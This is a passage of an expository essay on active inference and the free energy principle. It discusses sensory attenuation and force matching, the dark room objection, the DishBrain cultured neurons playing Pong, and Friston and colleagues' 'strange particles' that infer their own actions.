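With the more precise sensor, acting lowers F by 1.6 instead of 1. But the precise sensor also pulls the belief further from 37, so a reflex that compares the sensation with the brain's current belief can return the animal to 37 more slowly. Suppose the animal revises its belief, acts until the reading matches that belief, and then repeats both steps. With equal variances, the belief goes 36, 36.5, 36.75 and reaches 36.94 on the fifth round. With the precise sensor, it goes 35.4, 35.72, 35.98 and reaches only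 36.34 by the fifth round.

Both animals eventually reach 37, as long as the expectation of 37 doesn't change. But an intention to move may last only a second or so, and if the belief rises too slowly in that time, the movement may hardly happen.

### Discounting the evidence of not moving

At the start of a movement, the brain predicts that the body is moving, but the senses correctly indicate that it is still. The brain can remove this error either by giving up the prediction or by moving the body. If it gives the senses a lot of weight, it will give up the prediction, so it must briefly reduce that weight in order to move.

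Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that this is why self-produced sensations feel weak, an effect called sensory attenuation. For instance, people cannot easily tickle themselves. Brown and colleagues treat the effect as a requirement for moving, whereas earlier theories treated it as a quirk of motor control.

Brown and colleagues simulated a subject that can produce a force and also feel forces from outside. Touch registers both, but proprioception registers only the subject's own force, so the subject can tell them apart only through proprioception. In the subject's model, sensory precision falls as the subject's own force rises, and a parameter γ controls how much. Brown and colleagues then gave the subject a brief prior belief that it was pushing.

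With γ = 6, the belief persisted and the reflex produced the force. With γ = 2, sensory evidence overwhelmed the belief, so the subject inferred with great confidence that nothing was happening, and its action was "profoundly suppressed". Brown and colleagues also varied γ from 6 to −4. They describe the force at γ = 2 as about half its maximum, so movement seems to fade gradually as attenuation weakens. They compare the failure to the immobility of some people with schizophrenia, and to athletes who "choke" when they pay too much attention to a movement they have practised for years.

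The reflex also depends on precision, which Parr and colleagues treat as its gain. Too much precision makes the reflex brisk and exaggerated, as doctors see in patients with damage to the pathways from the motor cortex. In the equations that Brown and colleagues use, precision likewise weights the error that drives action. Turning down precision everywhere would therefore protect the belief that starts a movement but weaken the reflex that carries it out. Brown and colleagues sketch an anatomy that could avoid this problem. They place the errors that revise beliefs in the thalamus and have cells in the spinal cord drive the muscles, so a brain could in principle turn down precision in the thalamus without changing it in the spinal cord. They call this mapping speculative.

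### Why people press too hard

The main evidence comes from force matching. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. The researchers told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The first push, by a motor, was 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a letter. Over eight turns the force rose by 3.2 newtons on average, or 38% per turn. Apparently, each person was trying to match the other's force but felt their own pushes as weaker than they were.

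Shergill and colleagues then tested 12 people alone. A motor pressed on the left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person tried to reproduce it. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed on the finger with their other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. On a graph of reproduced force against original force, the line for direct pressing had an intercept 0.53 newtons higher than the line for the joystick and was 49% steeper, so people used roughly 2 newtons to match 1.

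Later work confirmed the effect in much larger groups. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 121 people and estimated that a directly self-produced force feels 38% weaker than the same force produced through a slider. In another dataset, the reduction was about 41% for 19 healthy people but 27% for 19 people with schizophrenia, who therefore judged the force more accurately. *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* (2026) asked people which of two forces was stronger and also found that self-touch feels weaker.

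The attenuation of self-generated touch depends on what people expect to feel. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found it even when the fingers unexpectedly failed to meet. Some later experiments suggested that action makes predicted touch feel stronger if the active hand feels no contact, but Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, defend the original finding.

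Brown and colleagues link precision to felt strength by assuming that people report the lower end of their confidence interval. If someone estimates a self-produced force at 2 newtons, give or take 0.8, and an external force at 2 newtons, give or take 0.3, the first would feel like 1.2 newtons and the second like 1.7. With this assumption, the simulation reproduced the excessive pressing over a wide range of forces.

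Brown and colleagues also simulated schizophrenia by weakening the attenuation and making the subject's prior beliefs much more precise so that it could still move. The subject now matched forces accurately, but when it pressed a finger on its hand, it falsely inferred that something was also pushing the hand against the finger. The reflex works only while the sensed force is lower than the predicted one, and with both so precise, the subject could explain the shortfall only by an opposing push. The same two changes thus produced both the better force matching and a false belief resembling some delusions.

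Valè and colleagues criticise the assumption about confidence intervals as seemingly ad hoc and argue that it conflicts with other research on perception. They also note that the simulation reversed the order of the task, because the subject produced a force first and the external force was then set to match it. In their own model, the brain predicts the touch and scales the sensation down in proportion, which makes external events stand out. Since such predictions are noisy, the model implies that people's direct presses should vary more from trial to trial than their slider settings, even at the same average force. They found this extra variability in every dataset. Brown and colleagues' model permits it but does not require it.

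Another difficulty is that the experiments measure touch on the left finger, which is resting. According to active inference, the brain needs to discount evidence that the right hand is not moving, because that is the hand that presses. People also move the right hand when they use a joystick, yet they then feel the force on the left finger at close to full strength. Force matching is therefore good evidence that the brain predicts the results of its actions, but weak evidence that it must discount its senses to act.

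### Whether manufactured evidence counts

If a creature makes its own predictions come true, the result may not support anything. Hohwy describes active inference as sampling the world for evidence that would support one's hypotheses. His example is someone who suspects a burglar and goes to the window to look for a footprint in the snow. Looking is a legitimate test because the snow might be clean. If the person made the print with a boot, it would not support the suspicion, because it would be there with or without a burglar.

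The shivering animal caused the reading it predicted, which seems to put it closer to the person with the boot. The reading is still good evidence that the animal's temperature is now about 37, because the sensor still responds to temperature, but it is no evidence that the animal would have been at 37 without shivering.

A reading of 37 is also some evidence that shivering works. If shivering reliably brings the temperature to around 37, readings should centre on 37 with a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the temperature and 1 from the sensor. If shivering does nothing, they should centre on 35 with the same variance. A reading of 37 is therefore about 2.7 times as probable if shivering works. The animal produced this evidence itself, but it still counts because the attempt could have failed.

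A problem arises when an action changes the sensor's reading but not the body's temperature. A child who wants to stay home from school can hold the thermometer against a hot-water bottle. An animal that could warm its sensor in this way would get its reading of 37 and its free energy of 0 while its body stayed at 35. The formula for F does not distinguish warming the sensor from warming the body. The animal could tell them apart only if its model included the action's effect on the sensor, or if it had another sensor elsewhere.

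The evidence a creature produces by acting can be genuine, but it is mostly evidence about what the creature and its surroundings do together. Each time the cell swims into rich fluid, it gains evidence about where it tends to end up, but very little about the rest of the pond.

### Models that confirm their own mistakes

Learning makes the problem harder, because an agent that learns from the results of its actions also chooses which results it will see. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, study this with a simulated agent that must find its way towards food, as a bacterium does. They note that no organism can model its whole environment. Learning only what matters for behaviour takes fewer resources, and an agent does this automatically if it learns while pursuing its goals, since it only meets the situations those goals lead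 it into.

Such models can be useful without being accurate. But Tschantz and colleagues found that learning in this way can make an agent settle too early on a poor model, which then guides the actions that supply its next data. Agents that explored purely for information learned more accurate models but needed more data. Agents that combined goals and exploration through expected free energy avoided settling early on a poor model and still learned simple models suited to their tasks.

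An agent can get stuck with a wrong model when its predictions determine where it looks. Suppose a cell can feed in two places. Its model predicts food 70% of the time in the east and 20% of the time in the west, but the true figures are 70% and 90%. If the cell always goes where it expects food more often, it goes east and finds food seven times out of ten, as predicted. These observations are good evidence about the east, but the cell never gets any about the west, so it can live its whole life without observing anything that counts against its model.

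Seeking information helps if the cell is unsure about the west. But if it is confident in its figure of 20%, it will expect to learn almost nothing by going there. The agent calculates expected information gain from its current model, so this measure is a poor guide to mistakes that the model rules out. Some randomness in choosing actions would help, because the cell would occasionally go west even when its model gave it no reason to.

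Some mistakes are worse because acting on them produces evidence that seems to confirm them. Someone who believes that the neighbours are unfriendly may avoid them, and the neighbours may then stop saying hello. The prediction that they won't say hello becomes accurate, but the belief that they are unfriendly is still wrong. Further encounters would only strengthen that belief if the person kept behaving the same way. Low prediction error therefore shows that a model fits the input its agent tends to get, but how well it fits the rest of the world depends on how widely the agent has explored.

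### The dark room

If brains only minimise prediction error, it seems people should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since very little in it would surprise them. Sun and Firestone (2020) revived this old objection and started an exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

One reply is that people do not expect to be in dark rooms. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that some predictions about the body, such as being fed, have high precision from birth. A person in a dark room gets hungry, the prediction error grows, and the person has to leave to reduce it. Likewise, in the temperature example, a room that keeps the animal at a steady 35 is entirely predictable to an outside observer, but the animal's free energy never falls below 1 while it stays there.

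This answers the simple version of the objection only if the animal doesn't learn from the room. If it took each new belief as its next expectation, with the variances unchanged, its expectation would go from 37 to 36 to 35.5, and its free energy would go from 1 to 0.25 to 0.06. It would soon be content at 35. Minimising free energy moment by moment doesn't hold the expectation at 37 against all the evidence, so something else has to. Evolution could, because animals whose expectations drifted to 35 left fewer descendants. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means natural selection explains why the animal leaves the room, and prediction error only describes how.

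Sun and Firestone call this reply "elegant" in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* but still press the problem. One difficulty is that people often predict things they don't want. Someone who has run out of money may fully expect to be hungry tomorrow and still look for food. Defenders can say that this person has two predictions at different levels, a realistic one about tomorrow and a stubborn one about being fed. But the stubborn one then behaves exactly like a desire, and it's not clear what calling it a prediction adds.

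A second reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error over the long term means minimising expected free energy, which favours actions that bring information. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn there, so it leaves to explore. Simulated agents do behave this way, and the reply does not depend on a fixed expectation about food or warmth.

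But it covers only exploration that reduces uncertainty. Sun and Firestone had already noted that people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, sometimes for the sake of the surprise itself. A first ride may teach someone what rollercoasters are like, but many people ride the same one a tenth time, when there is little left to learn. Van de Cruys and colleagues can reply that predictions also gain precision through habit and through learning from other people, so that people can come to expect themselves to give to charity. They also apply this to hunger strikers, whose other commitments outweigh the prediction of being fed.

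This account explains less as it covers more cases, because it can fit opposite outcomes. If a person eats, the prediction of being fed was precise, and if the person refuses food, some other prediction was more precise. Explaining the difference would require measuring or deriving the precisions before seeing what the person does. Klein, a philosopher who largely sided with Sun and Firestone, makes a related point by comparing theories of grammar. Two theories can allow the same sentences while only one describes how speakers produce them. Similarly, a theory that can redescribe every motive as a prediction may still be wrong about how brains, with their limits of space, speed and energy, produce motivation. The dark room doesn't refute active inference, but it shows how much the explanation depends on priors that the theory alone does not specify.

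### Neurons that play Pong

In simulations, the programmer decides what the agent expects. Brett Kagan and colleagues instead tested a closed loop with living cells, and reported the results in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Their system, DishBrain, connects a culture of neurons to a version of the video game Pong. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the work, describes the set-up. Each culture had about a million cortical cells, either from rodent embryos or grown from human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes. Stimulation in a "sensory" region signalled the ball's position, and activity in a "motor" region moved the paddle.

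The feedback was based on the free energy principle. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received brief, regular stimulation, and when it missed, they received irregular stimulation that they could not predict. They got no food or other conventional reward for a hit. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should come to hit the ball more often.

Kagan and colleagues reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, which they did not see in the control conditions. In one control, silence replaced both kinds of feedback. In another, the ball bounced on after a miss, so missing had no special consequence. The cells still received information about the ball in both controls, so the apparent learning seems to depend on the cells' own activity changing their next input in a structured way, as circular causation requires.

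Balci and colleagues objected in *Neuron* in 2023 to the word "sentience" in Kagan and colleagues' title, arguing that the results did not justify talk of sentience or intelligence in a dish. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience only as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The cultures may well be sentient in that sense, but many readers will take the word to mean the capacity to feel, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

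It is less clear whether the cells were predicting anything. Irregular stimulation after a miss might simply disrupt the activity pattern that led to it, while patterns that lead to hits continue undisturbed. Over time the culture would spend longer in the patterns that hit the ball, without any model of the ball or expectations about it. This would still count as reducing surprise under the free energy principle, so the improvement is consistent with both explanations.

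*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a follow-up from August 2025, compared cultures from both sources with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns from reward. The cultures did better when the programs had only as much experience as the cultures could get in real time. This result concerns how fast the cultures learn and leaves open how they do it. A more direct test would follow misses with perfectly regular stimulation of the same strength and duration. If the cells improved just as much, disturbance would be the better explanation. If they stopped improving, it would be much harder to explain their behaviour without appealing to predictability.

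## Strange particles: systems that have to infer their own actions

If the brain moves the body by predicting sensations, it needs no separate report of what the muscles did, because it can sense whether the movement happened. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and colleagues, *Physics of Life Reviews*, 2023) generalises this arrangement. It defines a strange particle as one whose active states can affect its internal states only through its senses, just as events outside it do.

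Strangeness may be what separates agents from other self-evidencing things. All active particles act, but most have nothing that corresponds to a belief about acting. The argument that strange particles have such beliefs works if their own noise is negligible and each of their internal paths corresponds to a single belief. These are strong assumptions, and the one about noise may leave the particle with nothing to infer about its actions.

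### Sorting particles by their equations of motion

The classification starts from which states can influence which. Let η stand for external states, s for sensory, a for active and μ for internal. Each kind of state changes through a regular flow plus random noise, and the brackets show which states each flow depends on.

| State | Flow in an ordinary particle | Flow in a strange particle |
|---|---|---|
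| External | f(η, s, a) | f(η, s, a) |
| Sensory | f(η, s, a) | f(η, s, a) |
| Active | f(s, a, μ) | f(s, a, μ) |
| Internal | f(s, **a**, μ) | f(s, μ) |

A strange particle differs from an ordinary one in that its internal flow does not depend on its active states. Its internal states still influence its active states, so its beliefs can still guide what it does.

A heating system can illustrate all the kinds of particle. A temperature logger on a wall is close to an inert particle, which has no active states. The room affects its sensor and the sensor affects its memory, but the memory affects nothing outside. If an engineer lets the logger switch a boiler on and off, and counts the boiler as part of the system, the system becomes an active particle. An active particle is dissipative if noise disturbs its own states and conservative if that noise is negligible, so electronics with frequent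 random faults would make the system dissipative. If the electronics are reliable and a wire from the boiler signals to the controller whether the boiler is firing, the system is an ordinary conservative particle. If the engineer removes the wire, the system becomes a strange particle.

The system moves into the more interesting class when it loses direct information about its own actions, because it then has to infer them.

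Noise is often negligible in large things because independent fluctuations average out. The mean of a million fluctuations typically varies a thousand times less than a single one. Friston and colleagues therefore treat strange particles as a subset of conservative particles, whose noise is negligible.

In a strange particle, active states do not directly influence internal states. *Comment on "Path integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things"* (Albarracin, 2024) reverses this, describing the active states as "not directly influenced by internal states". But internal states have no direct effect on sensory or external states in any particle. If they had none on active states either, they would affect only themselves, and there would be no circular causation.

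### Paths instead of states

The 2023 version of the principle gives probabilities to whole trajectories, or paths, instead of single states. In *An exciting path ahead*, Pagnoni (2023) welcomes this because a steady state is hard to reconcile with organisms that change dramatically during their lives and still remain the same individual, such as a caterpillar that turns into a moth.

Physicists assign each path a number called its action, which is unrelated to the actions an agent takes. The path of least action is the most probable one. In a conservative particle, the active and internal states always follow this path, given how the sensory states change.

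Friston and colleagues describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and further rates of change at one moment, and extrapolate from these. In *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) object that this approximation holds only over some interval of time, which the paper calls "relevant" without giving its length. They also suspect that some systems would need extra terms for periodic motion.

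This is a fair complaint, because many actions are rhythmic. Suppose a hand swings between −1 and 1 along a sine wave that repeats about every 6.3 units of time, and the description stops at the third rate of change. After 1 unit, the description gives the hand's position as 0.83, close to the true 0.84. After 3 units, it gives −1.5, which is outside the swing, while the true position is 0.14. More terms would keep the description accurate for longer, so the approach isn't wrong, but a belief about a "path" may cover only the beginning of what people would call an action.

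### Why noise-free particles seem to plan

The conservative limit also introduces expected free energy. In a conservative particle, the sensory path determines the active and internal paths, so their entropy given the sensory path is zero. From here on, the letters stand for whole paths.

Bayes' rule implies that p(a) × p(s | a) = p(s) × p(a | s). If the sensory path settles the active path, then p(a | s) = 1 for every sensory path that can accompany a. Taking logarithms and averaging over those sensory paths gives

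−ln p(a) = D[ p(s | a) ‖ p(s) ]

The left side is the surprisal of the active path. The right side measures how much the sensations accompanying this path differ from the particle's sensations in general. This difference is the risk term of expected free energy if typical sensations count as preferred ones. The other term, ambiguity, is zero because the sensory states have no noise of their own.

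For example, suppose a particle can have three sensory histories, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It swims left in the first two and right in the third. Swimming left has a probability of 0.8, so its surprisal is 0.223. Given that the particle swims left, the first two histories have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and the divergence of this distribution from the original one is also 0.223. For swimming right, the surprisal and the divergence are both 1.609. An observer could explain why the particle usually swims left by saying that it prefers the sensations that go with swimming left.

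This falls well short of planning in the everyday sense, because the equation holds whenever one variable can be inferred with certainty from another. For example, a thermometer's reading is enough to tell whether the temperature is above freezing, so the surprisal of "above freezing" equals the divergence between readings above freezing and readings in general. This doesn't mean that the thermometer is trying to stay warm. Showing that a particle plans would require evidence about its mechanism, such as a process that compares possible outcomes before the particle moves.

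### How internal paths come to encode beliefs about action

The belief about action then follows in four steps.

1. In a strange particle, the only outside influence on the internal states comes through the sensory states. The active states are on the far side of the senses, together with the external states.
2. The internal states have no noise, so the sensory path settles the internal path (given the starting state). Someone who knows the sensory path therefore learns nothing more about the external and active paths by looking inside. Formally, p(μ, η, a | s) = p(μ | s) × p(η, a | s).
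3. Each sensory path thus goes with a most likely internal path, and also with a probability distribution over external and active paths.
4. One can pair the two, and read the internal path as encoding the distribution: q(η, a) = p(η, a | s).

For an ordinary particle, the corresponding belief is q(η) = p(η | s, a), which is about external paths only and is conditioned on both the sensory and active paths. A strange particle's belief is conditioned on the sensory path alone, and it is about the active path as well as external paths. The particle's own movements are then hidden causes of its sensations, as the weather or another animal might be.

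The quantity that measures the quality of this belief is generalised free energy:

F = D[ q(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s) ] − ln p(s)

It is ordinary variational free energy with active paths added to the hidden causes. It also equals the average, under q, of ln q(η, a) − ln p(η, s | a) − ln p(a). The last term penalises belief in actions that are improbable for the particle. In the conservative limit, −ln p(a) is expected free energy, as shown above. A strange particle's belief about what it is doing therefore combines sensory evidence with a prior that favours actions probable for it. When the evidence is too weak relative to the prior, the belief can be wrong, roughly as when someone half-hears their phone in the morning and believes they are already getting up.

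### A fish that takes its food to be delivered

"Action" can now mean either the path that the active states actually take or the distribution over such paths that the internal states encode. The two tend to agree, partly because the encoded belief helps to produce the actual path, but they can differ.

Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that believes its food is delivered to it. An onlooker would see the fish swim towards the food. The fish only sees the food get larger, which is also what it would see if it stayed still and the food drifted closer.

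Suppose the fish's model assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to the fish swimming while the food stays put, and 0.8 to the food drifting while the fish stays put. The growing image of the food is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change these beliefs. But the fish can also feel water rushing along its body. If this sensation has a probability of 0.8 when the fish swims and 0.1 when it doesn't, the fish should now believe with a probability of 0.67 that it is swimming. This change in belief lowers the generalised free energy, counting only the sensation of water, from 1.89 to 1.43 nats. A fish without that sense would swim just as well, but would continue to believe, wrongly, that it was probably staying put.

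The example is hard to reconcile with the derivation, which defines the encoded belief as the exact probability of each action given the sensory path. If fish nearly always swim when their food looms, the exact probability of swimming is close to 1, and a strange particle could not keep believing that it was not swimming. The fish must either be using an inaccurate model or have no belief about its own movement. It may represent only the distance between itself and the food. That distance does shrink, so the fish would be right about it and have no belief about which of them was moving.

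### Handwriting and eye movements

In Friston and colleagues' simulations, the beliefs come from an explicit generative model. In one, a two-jointed arm produces something like handwriting. The arm's internal states follow equations that ecologists first used for competing species, so a few states take turns dominating. Each dominant state stands for a point in space, and in the model this point pulls the hand towards it as if by an elastic band. The model then predicts the joint positions that the arm should sense. The active states adjust the forces at the joints until the sensed positions match the predicted ones, and the hand traces a series of loops.

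The arm generates the forces itself, but the model attributes the movement to the pull of an elastic band that doesn't exist. The arm still produces the writing because both causes imply the same movement. The internal states have no direct access to the forces and must rely on signals from the joints and eyes, so the arm has the same pattern of connections as a strange particle. It also shows more clearly than the fish that a system's action can succeed even when its belief about the cause is false.

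In the eye-movement simulation, the agent also chooses between actions, using expected free energy as in the face task described earlier. In its model, gaze direction is a hidden cause of both what falls on the retina and the signals from the eye muscles. When the agent selects a new place to look, the predicted muscle signals change and the eye moves to match them.

These simulations show that beliefs about movement can drive movement without any direct signal of it. The four-step derivation is supposed to show that a belief about action follows from how a system's parts are connected. The simulations don't test this, because the programmers wrote the generative models, including how uncertain each model is about what the body is doing.

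### Whether anything is left to infer

The missing arrow alone doesn't guarantee the independence in step 2, because internal states still affect active states directly. A random fault in the heating system's controller carries over to the boiler, so someone who saw the fault would learn something about the boiler that they couldn't learn from the sensor's history. The table gives the probability that the boiler is firing just after a cold reading, for different sources of error.

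| Source of error | For someone who knows the reading | For someone who also sees the controller call for heat |
|---|---|---|
| Controller misses 1 cold reading in 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Boiler fails on 1 call in 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The independence fails when the controller makes errors, because looking inside then changes the probability from 0.9 to 1. It holds in the other two rows. In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) attribute the same kind of independence, in strange particles that have beliefs about some of their own beliefs, to "the form of the coupling". But the coupling is the same in all three rows of the table, so the coupling alone does not guarantee independence. The internal states must also have negligible noise, a condition their particles meet by the definition of a strange particle.

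Human brains may not satisfy this condition at the scale of single movements, if Valè and colleagues are right that noisy predictions make people's presses vary. Slower patterns of activity across very many neurons might be closer to noise-free.

The row without errors satisfies the assumption perfectly. In that row, the sensory path determines what the boiler does, so p(η, a | s) gives one active path a probability of 1 and every other active path a probability of 0. The assumption that lets the internal path encode a belief about action therefore also makes that belief trivial, because the particle can still be uncertain about the room and the weather but not about its own actions.

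A settled question may still take effort to answer, such as whether a long number is prime. This would help if the derivation described a calculation, but it only pairs internal paths with probabilities, and that pairing exists whether or not anything in the system works out the answer. Uncertainty about the starting state doesn't help much either. If nobody knows whether the boiler was firing at the beginning, its present state is uncertain too, but in most systems this uncertainty matters less as the sensory record gets longer.

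A better repair is to allow noise only in the active states, as in the middle row. The internal path is still independent of the active path given the senses, but the senses no longer fully determine the actions, so the system has something to infer. A biological example would be a muscle that sometimes responds weakly to the same nerve signal. The drawback is that p(a | s) is no longer always 1, so the equation that linked actions to expected free energy gains an extra term, the average of −ln p(a | s).

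This term can be large. Suppose a particle has two equally common movements that always feel alike. Each has a surprisal of 0.693, but neither has any risk, because the sensations that come with it are the particle's typical ones. The particle has to guess which movement it is making, and its preferences among sensations can't explain why it makes one rather than the other. If the muscles are only slightly noisy, the original equation remains approximately true, but the uncertainty about action is also small.

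The uncertainty can also be in the particle's model, since a creature need not know the equations that govern its own body. The simulations work this way, and brains presumably do too. The belief is then no longer the exact probability of each action given the senses, so the derivation can't guarantee that a strange particle has it, and one would have to find the model in the system.

### Whether each internal path encodes one belief

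Step 4 assumes that each internal path corresponds to only one belief. If a path corresponded to several, there would be no fact about which one it encoded, and the step would fail. Friston and colleagues conjecture a one-to-one mapping that would rule this out. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith consider the metacognitive beliefs in their account well defined "for a large class of strange particles", under analogous conditions.

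A basic thermostat doesn't meet this requirement. It turns the heating on at both 12 °C and 17 °C, so its internal state is the same in both cases, although the lower temperature makes cold weather outside more probable. A one-to-one mapping from sensory to internal paths is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if all the sensory paths that lead to the same internal path also implied the same probabilities for what is happening outside and what the particle is doing. The thermostat fails even this weaker test, and so would most systems with rich senses and a simple interior.

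The logging thermostat passes, because its memory preserves every reading. Suppose its boiler fails on one call in ten. The room warms up within the hour with probability 0.95 if the boiler fires and 0.05 if it doesn't. After a cold reading, the probability that the boiler fired is therefore 0.99 if the room warms up and 0.32 if it stays cold. The log differs between the two cases, so by the definition in step 4 the logging thermostat believes, after a cold hour, that its boiler has probably failed. But it has no alarm and no other way to heat the room, so it keeps calling for heat.

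The mapping therefore guarantees that the particle's internal path contains information about its actions, but not that anything in the particle uses that information. In the simulated eye, the internal states do use the sensed direction of gaze to interpret what is on the retina. This feature of how the system works is a much stronger reason than the one-to-one mapping to say that the system has a belief about where it is looking.

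It is also unclear whether people are strange particles. Copies of outgoing signals that stay within the brain don't matter, because they run from one internal state to another. But the ventral spinocerebellar tract, a nerve pathway from the spinal cord to the cerebellum, seems to carry information about the activity of the spinal circuits that drive the muscles. If those circuits count as active states, the pathway gives active states a direct influence on internal states, which strange particles lack, and people are ordinary particles. If the circuits count as internal and only the muscles are active, people may be strange particles. Friston and colleagues need a reason to classify the circuits one way rather than the other, especially if the difference between ordinary and strange particles is supposed to matter for sentience.

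### "Apparent autonomy or agency"

In both versions of their abstract, Friston and colleagues stop short of saying that strange particles infer anything. In an earlier preprint, they wrote that these particles "(look as if they) infer their own actions". In the published version, they write that the particles "can be described as inferring their own actions", which gives them "apparent autonomy or agency". The wording thus shifts from how the particles look to how someone can describe them. They end the published abstract by suggesting that strange particles "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour".

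Friston expresses the same caution in *The Physics of 'As If'*, arguing that a self-evidencing system may minimise complexity, so that it "looks as if" it makes simplifying approximations.

Some commentators go further than the paper does. Pagnoni equates strange particles with "the category of sentient beings" and credits them with a "temporally-extended sense of Self", arguing that their models must include beliefs about the possible consequences of their own actions. The derivation yields only a belief about which actions occur, which the logging thermostat also has. A sense of self would also need something like a belief that the same thing produced yesterday's actions and today's. Albarracin errs in the other direction by writing that strange particles have "an illusion of autonomy or agency". Calling the agency "apparent" leaves open whether it is real, but calling it an illusion implies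 that it isn't. An illusion also needs someone to have it, and the equations don't show that a strange particle seems to itself to be an agent.

Sheikhbahaee and colleagues object that the paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They distinguish systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics from systems that plan to achieve goals they explicitly represent. A strange particle could easily have the first property without the second, because the missing arrow concerns how the particle gets information about its actions, not whether it represents a goal. Whether strange particles are agents therefore depends on further premises.

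They also say it may be premature to connect strange particles with sentience. They are willing to call self-evidencing systems sentient in a thin sense, meaning that information matters to these systems because it is relevant to their survival. But they warn against confusing this with consciousness, which they think probably needs a complex architecture that integrates a model of the world.

The "as if" language keeps Friston and colleagues from claiming that small particles have goals, but Sheikhbahaee and colleagues object to it because the classification also covers people. If every particle only behaves as if it had goals, then so does a person who wants to see a friend. Pagnoni accepts something like this for representations, holding that organisms behave "as if" they use a model when there are really only probabilistic landscapes that constrain their behaviour. It is harder to accept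 for goals that someone consciously has. Friston and colleagues could avoid the problem by saying that "as if" describes the minimum that is true of any strange particle, and that more is true of some.

### Hofstadter's strange loop

The name "strange particle" recalls the "strange loop" of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter used this term for a hierarchy in which moving steadily up or down through the levels leads back to the start. In M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, for instance, two hands draw each other. An artist is normally on a different level from the drawing, but here each hand is on both levels. Hofstadter thought that the self arises from such a loop, in which a brain's symbols come to represent the brain that contains them.

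A strange particle also has a loop of circular causation between its beliefs, movements and sensations. But these are all physical events on one level, like a controller switching on a boiler and a sensor registering the warmth. Following the loop never leads from one level to another, such as from a picture to the person drawing it.

A strange particle's belief faintly resembles self-reference, because part of the particle encodes a belief about another part of the same particle. That gives two levels, but the belief is about the active states, not the internal states that encode it, so it is not about itself. The metacognitive particles of Da Costa and Sandved-Smith don't achieve full self-reference either. Their internal states form a one-way chain in which each level is hidden from those above it, so higher levels can have beliefs about lower ones, but no level has a belief about the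 top level.

Sheikhbahaee and colleagues are more sympathetic to the comparison. They suggest that the circular causation in a strange particle's beliefs about its own actions may help to explain the strange loops in some complex adaptive systems, but add that a self-referential system need not be sentient or conscious, even if conscious brains are self-referential. In the epilogue to their paper, Friston and colleagues admit to some "poetic licence". That applies at least as much to the word "strange" as to "sentient", because their definition describes a particular pattern of wiring with very little noise, which even a thermostat can have.

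## Representing oneself as the cause of one's actions

The fish that takes its food to be delivered acts well but has no sense of agency, which is a system's belief that it causes its own actions. In *Prediction, perception and agency*, Friston held that the principles behind perception can also explain this belief. Being self-evidencing is not enough to give a system this belief, though it can seem to be, because "self-referential" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

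### Three kinds of self-reference

A system can be self-referential in the sense that its output affects its input. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, mentions the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Two balls spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine down. This is circular causation, but the governor has no part that represents the governor itself.

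Self-evidencing is a circle of support, and it can occur without a causal loop. The red shift of starlight supports the theory that explains it, but the theory has no effect on the stars. The cell that swims into rich fluid has both the circle of support and the causal loop, but its model represents only whether the fluid is rich or poor, not the cell itself.

Self-representation is different again, because it requires a model that includes the thing that has the model. A street map with a "you are here" arrow represents its own location, but it does not act on the street or gain support from anything it explains.

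Some systems, such as immune systems, seem to represent themselves but don't. Biologists often describe immune systems as telling self from other. But Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) point out in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that an immune system's components only recognise certain molecules, whatever their source, which is why the system sometimes attacks the body's own tissue.

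A system can also represent part of itself without representing itself as a cause. The shivering animal's model includes the animal's own temperature, but it need not include the fact that the animal's expectation of 37 °C makes it shiver.

### A blanket inside the blanket

In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) set out what a particle would need in order to represent itself as a cause. A strange particle has no beliefs about its own internal states, so it can't represent those states as causes of its actions.

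Sandved-Smith and Da Costa solve this problem by putting one particle inside another. Suppose an engineer adds a supervisor to the heating system. The supervisor receives a signal from the controller and can adjust the controller's settings, such as the weight given to the room sensor. The supervisor's input and output form a second Markov blanket inside the first. The controller is outside this inner blanket, so the supervisor can encode beliefs about it, just as the controller encodes beliefs about the room and the boiler. The supervisor then encodes beliefs about beliefs, which they call metacognition.

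On this theory, metacognition is active when the inner particle has active states that change the beliefs of the outer one. In people, these would be mental actions such as paying attention, which changes the precision of a belief. In passive metacognition there is no inner blanket, and some internal states get information about others only through the particle's ordinary senses. For instance, someone who suddenly can't taste coffee might wonder what is wrong with them.

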